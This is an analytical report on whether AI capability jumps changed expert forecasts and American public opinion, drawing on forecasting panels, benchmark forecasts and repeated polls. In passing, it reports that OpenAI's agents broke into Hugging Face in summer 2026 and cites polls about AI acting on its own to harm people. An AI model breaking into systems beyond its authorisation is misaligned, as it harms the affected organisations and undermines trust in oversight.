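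One likely reason is that people could score well on these questions mostly by not expecting sudden change in things that seldom change. The danger from advanced AI depends on things like whether developers can control systems much more capable than today's, and none of the 38 questions tested judgement of that. A near-zero correlation in a sample this size also doesn't rule out a modest real one. The Forecasting Research Institute describes its result as limited evidence so far and is waiting for the next group of questions, which come due in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

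Forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023, tracked by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, provide some older evidence on whether forecasters learn from being surprised. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. They had considered scores as high as the actual results very unlikely. By the second year, machine learning researchers' probabilities fitted the outcomes more closely, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The superforecasters' continued underestimation looks like the conservatism Edwards found in his poker chip experiments, although the researchers' knowledge of the field would also have helped them see what had changed.

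### The same people, nine months apart

Since mid-2025 the Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which computer scientists, economists, technologists, superforecasters and members of the public answer monthly surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's introductory white paper, describes it as a way to map what these groups believe about AI and why.

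The best evidence of updating comes from the eighth wave, in April and May 2026, when the Institute repeated a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panelists forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level ranking. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 includes the rise of humans. Each panelist assigned probabilities to the levels, and the Institute calculated each person's average level, weighted by those probabilities.

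*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that the mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts (+0.20), from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters (+0.39) and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public (+0.07). Superforecasters closed about half of their initial gap with the experts, while the public fell slightly further behind both groups.

These changes are small for nine months in which AI advanced quickly. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% ended within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a level, and 11% moved down by more than a level. The difference between the last two groups, about 40 people and 29, could easily be due to chance. People often answer a difficult question differently the second time even when they have learned nothing new, so some of the large moves are probably noise.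 The rise in the averages is better evidence of a real shift, and so is the change in the outcome superforecasters most often thought likeliest, from "technology of the decade" in the first wave to "technology of the century" in the eighth.

The scale measures impact, which could be good or bad, so higher ratings don't necessarily mean that people perceived more risk. We also can't tell from the comparison which event in those nine months changed people's views.

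In the eighth wave, an AI model also came close to the median expert's forecast for the end of 2026 before the survey had closed. The forecast was for a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can finish at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its chart at 3.1 hours.

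The experts' median forecast implied that METR's time horizon would double about every seven months. It doubled in under three weeks on METR's chart, which jumps whenever a strong model is added. The horizon at the end of the year will be a better test of the experts' judgement.

Experts made a clearer error in an earlier wave of the survey. In November and December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them to predict the best accuracy on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% within weeks of the survey closing.

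However, a reader of that report noted that the score was based on few problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 in the relevant set. The best earlier models had each solved a different one, three in total, so the new model added two to the problems AI systems had collectively solved. The 95% confidence interval around its 33% score runs from roughly 15% to 58%. The forecast was still too low, because the question resolves on the best score, which is already at least 33%. But five solved problems are not a precise measure of how fast AI was improving. Some panelists were also far from the median, with a quarter of the superforecasters expecting at least 60% by 2030.

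LEAP has no earlier forecast for AGI itself to compare with. Its eighth wave defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on nearly all their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, their median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. News reports tend to quote only 2050, which leaves out the 20% chance of no agreement this century. With that chance included, the year by which the experts would give even odds is nearer 2057, judging by the rest of their answers.

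### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP asked experts what percentage of its panelists would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of how AI had progressed. In the "rapid" scenario, AI would, among other things, outdo any human software engineer. LEAP's first report presented the average answer, 23%, as the chance that experts gave this scenario, and the figure became one of the survey's best-known results. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous writer titotal, sets out why the predicted share of panelists is different from the probability of the scenario.

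Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and 20% to choose it even if it isn't. The share she should predict is

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36, or 36%.

By the same calculation, if she predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and held the same view of her colleagues, her own probability of rapid progress would be only about 4%. The published figure could reflect either belief, depending on what panelists think of each other.

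Many panelists may also have misread the question, which ran to three and a half pages with its scenarios. At least one superforecaster said he had. In reply, the Institute changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that researchers can score a prediction about votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". It also said the error had little effect on the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that an error in one question out of 18 doesn't invalidate the report, but considered the question a key one because few of the others asked about AI progress in general. The numbers on updating come from the Richter scale question, so this error doesn't affect them.

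Another complaint is that panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" scenario had no scenario to choose. Even that one includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, and AI that can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. One of the report's authors answered that "best matching" also covers worlds slower than the slow scenario. That is a fair reading of the words, but describing so much progress at the low end may still have raised panelists' expectations.

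Good Judgment sells the services of superforecasters, so it has an interest in when AI will beat them at forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to the summary of a later wave on that question, arguing that "bullish" was the wrong word for what the superforecasters had said and that the full report was more cautious. Later that year, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's own leaderboard.

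### Surprise in both directions

Whether forecasters underestimate AI depends on what they are forecasting and how much they expected to begin with, although the tournament and LEAP could give the impression that they always do.

At the turn of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, collected forecasts for the coming year from 421 people, most of whom it found through social media and its newsletter. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared the group's median forecasts with what happened.

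| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
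| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This group's benchmark forecasts were close, with errors in both directions. The forecasters had some help from OpenAI's o3 results, which were announced around the time of the survey and had already raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Their forecasts of AI's effects in the world were less accurate. Revenue was nearly twice their median forecast. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. Capability rose about as fast as they had predicted while public concern hardly moved, which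 is evidence against the idea that alarm automatically follows capability.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected them later. So a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't show whose long-term timeline is right, much as accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament didn't show whose view of the danger was right.

An older tournament showed a similar split between benchmarks and other measures. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy paid for a set of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. These errors cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole had no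 bias towards fast or slow progress. Prieto doubted that all the non-benchmark measures were relevant, since one tracked the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions came due before or just after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they describe an earlier period.

The clearest case of forecasters expecting too much is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. It describes AI automating all programming and then reaching superintelligence within 2027. In early 2026, the group compared its predictions for 2025 with events and estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace.

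Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. The length of programming task that AI can complete was on schedule compared with the group's model from April 2025, but a third behind the graph it first published, which contained an error. The group rated most of its descriptive predictions as on pace, though it was grading its own work and these predictions leave more room for judgement. In a later assessment, it put overall progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

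Progress at two-thirds of the speed predicted in *AI 2027* is still very fast by the standards of most forecasters. AI moved faster in 2025 than the superforecasters of 2022 had expected, but more slowly than the AI Futures Project had expected. The project moved its forecast dates later over the course of that year.

### Why dates moved in opposite directions

The AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again in 2026, though it called the change slight in its second-quarter update. AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys of AI researchers, reported a median of 2042 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, down from 2047 in its previous survey. Metaculus forecasters were watching the same models, but their median date for the first "weakly general AI" moved later, from April 2027 to November 2027 and then, by July 2026, to August 2028.

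The AI Futures Project and Metaculus forecasters were predicting different things, however. The project's main milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Metaculus question requires one system to pass several different tests, including a demanding Turing test and learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with limited practice. A year of rapid progress in programming brings the first milestone closer but may do little to advance the second. Someone also has to run the Metaculus tests and publish the results, which AI companies gain little from doing, so the forecast date can move later even if a system that could pass already exists.

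The wording of a question can change forecasts more than years of AI progress do. In Grace's 2017 survey, researchers gave a date more than 70 years later when asked about every occupation instead of every task, while forecasts shifted by five years between two AI Impacts surveys. Wording also mattered in LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. Its experts gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI model on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Institute didn't count this as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released the models.

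Forecasters can also change the assumptions behind their dates. In its second-quarter update, the AI Futures Project said it would from then on assume in its forecasts that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no slowdown from governments. Some of its members already assumed this, but the change would make the others' dates earlier even without any news about AI.

The passage of time, by contrast, makes forecast dates later. Suppose a forecaster thinks a milestone is equally likely to arrive in any month, with even odds that it comes within two years. If a year goes by without it, she still gives even odds within two years, so her median date is a year later even though she hasn't changed her mind. Under this assumption, 16 months of waiting would by itself produce the 16-month slip on Metaculus from April 2027 to August 2028. Waiting can't explain why the other two forecasts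 moved earlier.

Changes in who takes part are harder to rule out. AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading conferences, and the field has grown so quickly that many researchers now eligible were students at the time of an earlier survey. If newcomers expect AGI sooner than established researchers do, the median forecast moves earlier even if nobody revises. Anyone can join the Metaculus question, which had about 1,800 forecasters by July 2026, and people can leave old forecasts in place. The AI Futures Project avoids most of this problem because the same few named people publish their dates and reasons each time, but they are far from typical forecasters.

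The remaining explanation, that forecasters really changed their minds, is best documented for the AI Futures Project, whose members list which evidence moved them, and for LEAP, which follows individuals. The AI Impacts result probably reflects some real revision, since LEAP's experts moved in the same direction over a similar period, but we can't tell how much from a repeated cross-section. The slip in the Metaculus forecast is weak evidence that anyone became less impressed by AI, because the odd list of tests and the passage of time could together account for most of it.

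### Risk if a capability arrives

These dates don't show whether people who expect AI sooner also see more danger. Researchers can study this more directly by having forecasters estimate a risk twice, once on the assumption that a certain capability exists and once without it.

LEAP's ninth wave asked experts to forecast, for both slow and rapid AI progress to 2030, the risk of a catastrophe in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports median forecasts of 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead governments to act before deaths on that scale.

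Most capability jumps change perceived risk by much less than the fivefold difference between the two scenarios, because they make the rapid scenario only somewhat more likely. If a person holds the experts' median views, treats these two scenarios as the only ones, and raises her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% after seeing a new model, her risk estimate for 2100 goes from 3.6% to 5.2%. Only a very strong signal would bring it close to the rapid scenario's 10%.

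The panel expects benefits from rapid progress too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that in the tenth wave, in June and July 2026, the median expert forecast 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, against 1.65 million if it is slow. Someone who comes to expect faster progress can therefore see more danger in AI and still become more favourable to it.

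In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers fixing problems in laboratory work. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but an existing model had done so by the time the study came out. Epoch AI connected this with the AI Digest forecasters' low estimate for OpenAI's risk rating, since both groups had underestimated what language models could do in biology.

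The experts' own answers, taken literally, meant that their estimate should now be 1.5%, but they could reasonably disagree. When a machine passes a test years early, the test may have been easier than it looked, as with chess in 1997. Experts who had pictured an AI virologist as part of a much more advanced world might decide that a model that answers written questions well is less dangerous than they had assumed. But a forecaster who lowers the importance of every test once AI passes it will never revise her view of the risk in response to a test result.

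Active Site, a research organisation, later ran a randomised trial to test whether access to mid-2025 language models improved people's practical laboratory skills, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts of the result. Superforecasters predicted it more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the outcome, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together, according to the Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also said that an outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful. The lowered estimates are a measured change in perceived risk after new information, unlike the answers about hypothetical capabilities.

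The pilot survey by METR and the Institute separated timing from danger most clearly, though it included only 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up before 2029 to three times its average rate between 2018 and 2024. The median was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. When they were asked to assume that AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so most of the disagreement about speed disappeared. The assumption that AI succeeded at day-long research tasks had no such effect, because many participants already expected this by 2027.

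The two groups also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a COVID-scale catastrophe and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' medians were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters had started so low that the gap stayed wide. In their written reasons, the experts generally assumed that the acceleration meant AGI and that AGI would change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it meant AGI, but expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes either way.

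## Opinion polls before and after capability jumps

Polls reach far more people than forecasting tournaments do, but their results depend heavily on question wording. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 80% of American adults interviewed by telephone in March 2026 were very or somewhat concerned about AI. About a week later, YouGov (2026) showed people a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked, and 47% ticked "concerned". The two questions are too different for the gap to show that concern fell.

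Results from different pollsters are easier to mistake for a trend when their questions are worded similarly. In January 2026, 59% of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly (RealClearPolling, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). The share was 71% in a May poll by Economist/YouGov (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and 64% in an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*). Because the three polls used different samples and questions, these figures don't establish that alarm rose in spring and eased by autumn. Measuring change requires one pollster to repeat a question in the same words, and Our World in Data notes that long-running series of this kind are rare for AI.

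### The rise after ChatGPT

The best series comes from the Pew Research Center, which since 2021 has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the exact dates of all six waves. In November 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited. On 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the figure was 38%. By the first week of August 2023 it was 52%. (Pew worded the 2021 question slightly differently, so the cleanest comparison starts in December 2022.)

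ChatGPT's release therefore had almost no immediate effect on this measure. The 14-point rise came over the next seven and a half months. During that time, access jumped as ChatGPT reached a hundred million monthly users, and OpenAI released GPT-4, a jump in capability. Thousands of people also signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and leading researchers signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Pew ran no survey wave between December and August, so we can't tell from its data which of these mattered most. Most of the change came from people with mixed feelings, as the "equally" group shrank from 46% to 36% while the "more excited" group fell from 15% to 10%.

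Since then the figure has hardly changed, at 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. Over those three years, OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than earlier models on ARC-AGI-1, and AI reached gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These results greatly surprised forecasters but had no visible effect on Pew's average.

The question itself may be part of the reason. Somebody who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 has no way to tell Pew that her concern has grown a lot since then. The question also asks about daily life, so a person who fears a distant catastrophe but likes her phone's assistant might choose "equally".

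The flat average also hides opposite changes among age groups. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30, but fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Worry about jobs may explain some of the rise among the young, since the share who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs went from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. But the older group also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs, so job worries can't explain the fall in that group.

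The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI, found in its 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey that 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast. The institute asked its AI safety questions in a supplement that year, after ChatGPT's release, so we can't use the answers to measure how much ChatGPT changed people's minds.

### Polls in 2026

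Quinnipiac has asked Americans three times whether AI will do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share who said "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Some of that increase may have come from people who had no opinion before, since that group shrank from 18% to 11%. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose more, from 56% to 70%.

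In the summer of 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and AI executives called for a slowdown. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 53% answered "more harm". Americans' views of AI in their own lives had worsened before these events, the most dramatic of the year, and did not worsen further during them.

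A question about catastrophe gives a similar result. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 5 October, 62% of registered voters said that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that this was roughly the same share as in August 2025. Opposition to letting AI choose targets for military strikes rose from 49% to 57% over the same period, so the polls could detect a change in opinion.

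The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has a more informative design than these repeated cross-sections because it interviewed the same 1,241 people twice, in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. In between, the longest time horizon on METR's chart roughly doubled. Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over ten years went from 41.9% to 39.5%. The average change in each person's answer was −1.4 points, with a 95% interval from −5.1 to +2.3, so a rise of more than about two points is unlikely.

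The centre's estimate is more precise because it followed individuals. The interval for the same question is about seven points wide when the centre follows the same people, and almost ten when it compares the two full samples as if they were unrelated. The correlation between people's first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean everybody kept the same relative position. Many people changed their answers, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

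### Is a three-point rise real?

In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll that ended on 20 September, the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll sampled 1,277 adults, according to the Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

Suppose the August sample was the same size. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one pair of samples to the next, is

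√(0.36 × 0.64 / 1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 3.8 points, so the 95% interval for the rise runs from roughly −1 to +7. Opinion may have worsened by as much as seven points or not at all. The true interval is probably a bit wider, because pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which adds some error. Reuters/Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll for a three-point rise to just reach statistical significance.

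September's reading was the highest since March, but this adds little evidence that opinion changed. If Reuters/Ipsos had asked every month, there would be seven readings, and the latest would be the highest one time in seven even if opinion had stayed the same.

A longer series of polls would help in two ways. First, averaging several polls reduces noise. If the three polls before the September events had averaged 36% and the three after 39%, the interval for the change would shrink to about +1 to +5 points, and chance alone would be an unlikely explanation. Second, a longer series would show whether the figure often moves by three points in ordinary months, in which case a three-point rise would mean much less. However, even a very long series couldn't show why opinion changed in September.

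Several other polls from that autumn asked directly about danger. Quinnipiac found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow development rather than stop it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought a slowdown would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported that in late October 57% said AI was bad for society but 50% said it was good for them personally. These polls show that worry was widespread after the summer, but they can't show whether that summer's events caused it because there are no earlier readings with the same wording.

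### Too many causes at once

Even if the rise from 36% to 39% was real, the release of GPT-6 Astra may not have caused it. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, between the two polls. That month, an Anthropic researcher publicly quit over the risk of human extinction, and another, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown, and news about the Hugging Face intrusion was still coming out. Residents and candidates across the country were also fighting over data centres before the November elections.

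The poll asked directly about one of these events, the calls for a slowdown. 69% said they had followed that news, though people tend to overstate how closely they follow the news. The public may also have learned of a capability jump mainly through the warnings, because executives who call for a slowdown are partly reacting to what the newest models can do. In that case, the warnings would account for only part of the effect, but the jump wouldn't have worried many people without them.

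Views on data centres are easier to separate from other views on AI because some pollsters ask about them on their own. In Annenberg's panel, opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, while expectations about AI's impact on the country stayed flat. A pollster who combined the two questions into an index of "attitudes to AI" would have reported a clear turn against AI and might have attributed it to the spring's new models. When Quinnipiac asked opponents for their reasons in March, 72% named electricity costs and 64% named water use, neither of which depends on how capable the models are.

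YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that in mid-September, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. President Trump had rejected calls to slow down AI, so some Democrats may have answered based on their opinion of him rather than of AI's risks.

### Questions that separate the causes

Quinnipiac came closest to measuring surprise in March 2026, when it asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. Of those asked, 51% said faster, 38% said about as fast as expected and 8% said not as fast. There was no earlier result to compare these with, but they can be compared with the same people's answers about concern.

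| Group | AI faster than expected | Very concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 56% | 44% |
| Men | 45% | 32% |
| Democrats | 58% | 49% |
| Independents | 50% | 42% |
| Republicans | 51% | 28% |

Women were both more surprised and more concerned than men, which fits the idea that surprise raises perceived risk. But Republicans and independents were equally surprised, and independents were far more likely to be very concerned, so something besides surprise explains at least that gap. Comparisons between groups are weak evidence about individuals, and hindsight bias may have affected the answers. A table comparing each respondent's surprise and concern would be more informative, ideally from a panel that had recorded their expectations beforehand.

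Since 2023, Bentley University and Gallup have also asked Americans whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse or about as well. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share who said "worse" fell between 2023 and 2026 by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Americans still judged AI to be worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both years. These changes are small given how enormously language models improved over the same period, which suggests that much of the progress did not change what most people think AI can do. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) points to one reason, reporting that about half of American adults did not use chatbots at all in February 2026.

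Pollsters can also ask which dangers worry people. When Quinnipiac made people choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. In the ABC News poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs and 33% a high risk of human extinction. If a pollster had also asked these questions in June, a jump in the hacking figure alone would suggest that people were reacting to the Hugging Face incident. A rise in all the figures would be more consistent with a general loss of confidence in AI.

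People can think a danger is likely without treating it as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. In the poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2% who did both. So only about 7% of those who thought extinction likely (2 out of 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with 6% of all voters. Some of the rest may have picked "likely" without thinking much about it, while others may believe in the danger but think politicians can't do anything about it.

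A poll's timing can help as much as its wording. Annenberg interviewed about half of its summer sample between 16 and 28 June and the other half between 7 and 19 July. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Comparing the two halves would be a small event study, but each half has a five-point margin of error, so only a change of about seven points or more would stand out. Both events also fell within the second interview period, so the comparison could not separate their effects.

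### Other countries

Comparing countries could separate some of these causes, because a new model comes out almost everywhere at once, while elections and disputes over data centres are more local. If worry rose in September 2026 in Japan, Brazil and Germany as well as in the United States, American politics would be a poor explanation. This test only works if pollsters asked the same question in each country before and after.

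Pew Research Center has asked about AI in the United States and 24 other countries, and found less concern in many of the others than in the United States. Because people in these countries heard about the same models, the difference suggests that national circumstances matter, such as trust in government or how people first encountered the technology. It doesn't show whether people in the less concerned countries react less to each new model.

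### When the public expects human-level AI

People who expect AGI in fifty years will react differently to a new model than people who believe AGI already exists, so it would help to know the public's timelines. For the most careful survey, reported in *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024, and 1,026 answered. Respondents first said whether AI would lead to each of six developments. For each one they expected, they then chose a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

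| Development | Share who expected it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

The researchers counted "will not happen" as a timeline answer. Most Swedish respondents gave this answer for human-level AI, so the median response was that it would never happen. Reporting only the dates given by people who expected it would have described the views of fewer than three in ten respondents.

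More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than machines that could do every job. These expectations can be reconciled, since a machine could outwit people without being able to do manual work such as plumbing. But the difference suggests that many people's fear of losing control isn't based on a forecast of steadily growing ability, so it might not change much when the forecast does.

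Fors Connolly and colleagues also grouped respondents by their pattern of answers. The largest group, 47%, expected benefits and few harms. In the second group, 42%, most people expected both medical breakthroughs and serious harms, including uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% expected little of either. News of a breakthrough could confirm both the hopes and the fears of people in the second group, and it might raise their concern no more than their excitement.

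Americans in the 2023 AIMS survey answered very differently. Their median estimate was two years until the first AGI, 34% thought it already existed, and only 2% thought it would never happen. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The Swedish survey described machines that could do every job and offered "will not" as an answer, while AIMS used the term "artificial general intelligence" without defining it and asked people to guess a number of years. The respondents who thought AGI already existed, whatever they meant by it, could not be surprised by a later model reaching it early.

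Neither survey shows whether the public's timelines have moved. The Swedish survey has had only one round, which ended before o3's results came out. Researchers have followed few people over time on a related question. Among them are the public members of the LEAP panel, who barely raised their estimates of AI's impact over nine months. YouGov asks Americans twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, but not when.

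### Did concern fade?

If people get used to AI as they get used to unusual weather, concern should peak after a shock and then subside. The longest-running test of this for extreme risk is a question YouGov first asked on 3 April 2023, three weeks after GPT-4's release and less than two weeks after the open letter for a pause. In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a follow-up poll that month, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. Concern about AI was 43% in YouGov's November survey and had dropped to 36% around the start of December 2024, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) reported that it then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June.

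The table sets this beside other repeated questions.

| Share who answered this way | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | – | 46%, then 43% | 36% | 37%, then 43% | – |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their job obsolete (Quinnipiac University Poll) | – | 24% | – | 21% | 30% |

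YouGov's figure fell from 46% to 36%, which is too large a drop to be sampling error, and Gallup's fell by nine points. Concern about extinction and overall harm faded after 2023, but Pew found no such decline in unease about AI in daily life. Similarly, Moore and colleagues found that people stopped remarking on extreme temperatures even though their mood still suffered.

But the shifting-baseline account doesn't explain why concern came back, which happened at different times in different polls. YouGov's figure recovered in spring 2025, although the six-point change was only just outside the margin of error, while Gallup's and Quinnipiac's rose between 2025 and 2026. Perhaps each new kind of ability resets the process, because people had got used to chatbots but not to agents that work on their own for hours. Or the earlier fall may have had little to do with getting used to AI. If the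 warnings of spring 2023 had raised concern, it would have fallen once they left the news, whether or not the models kept improving.

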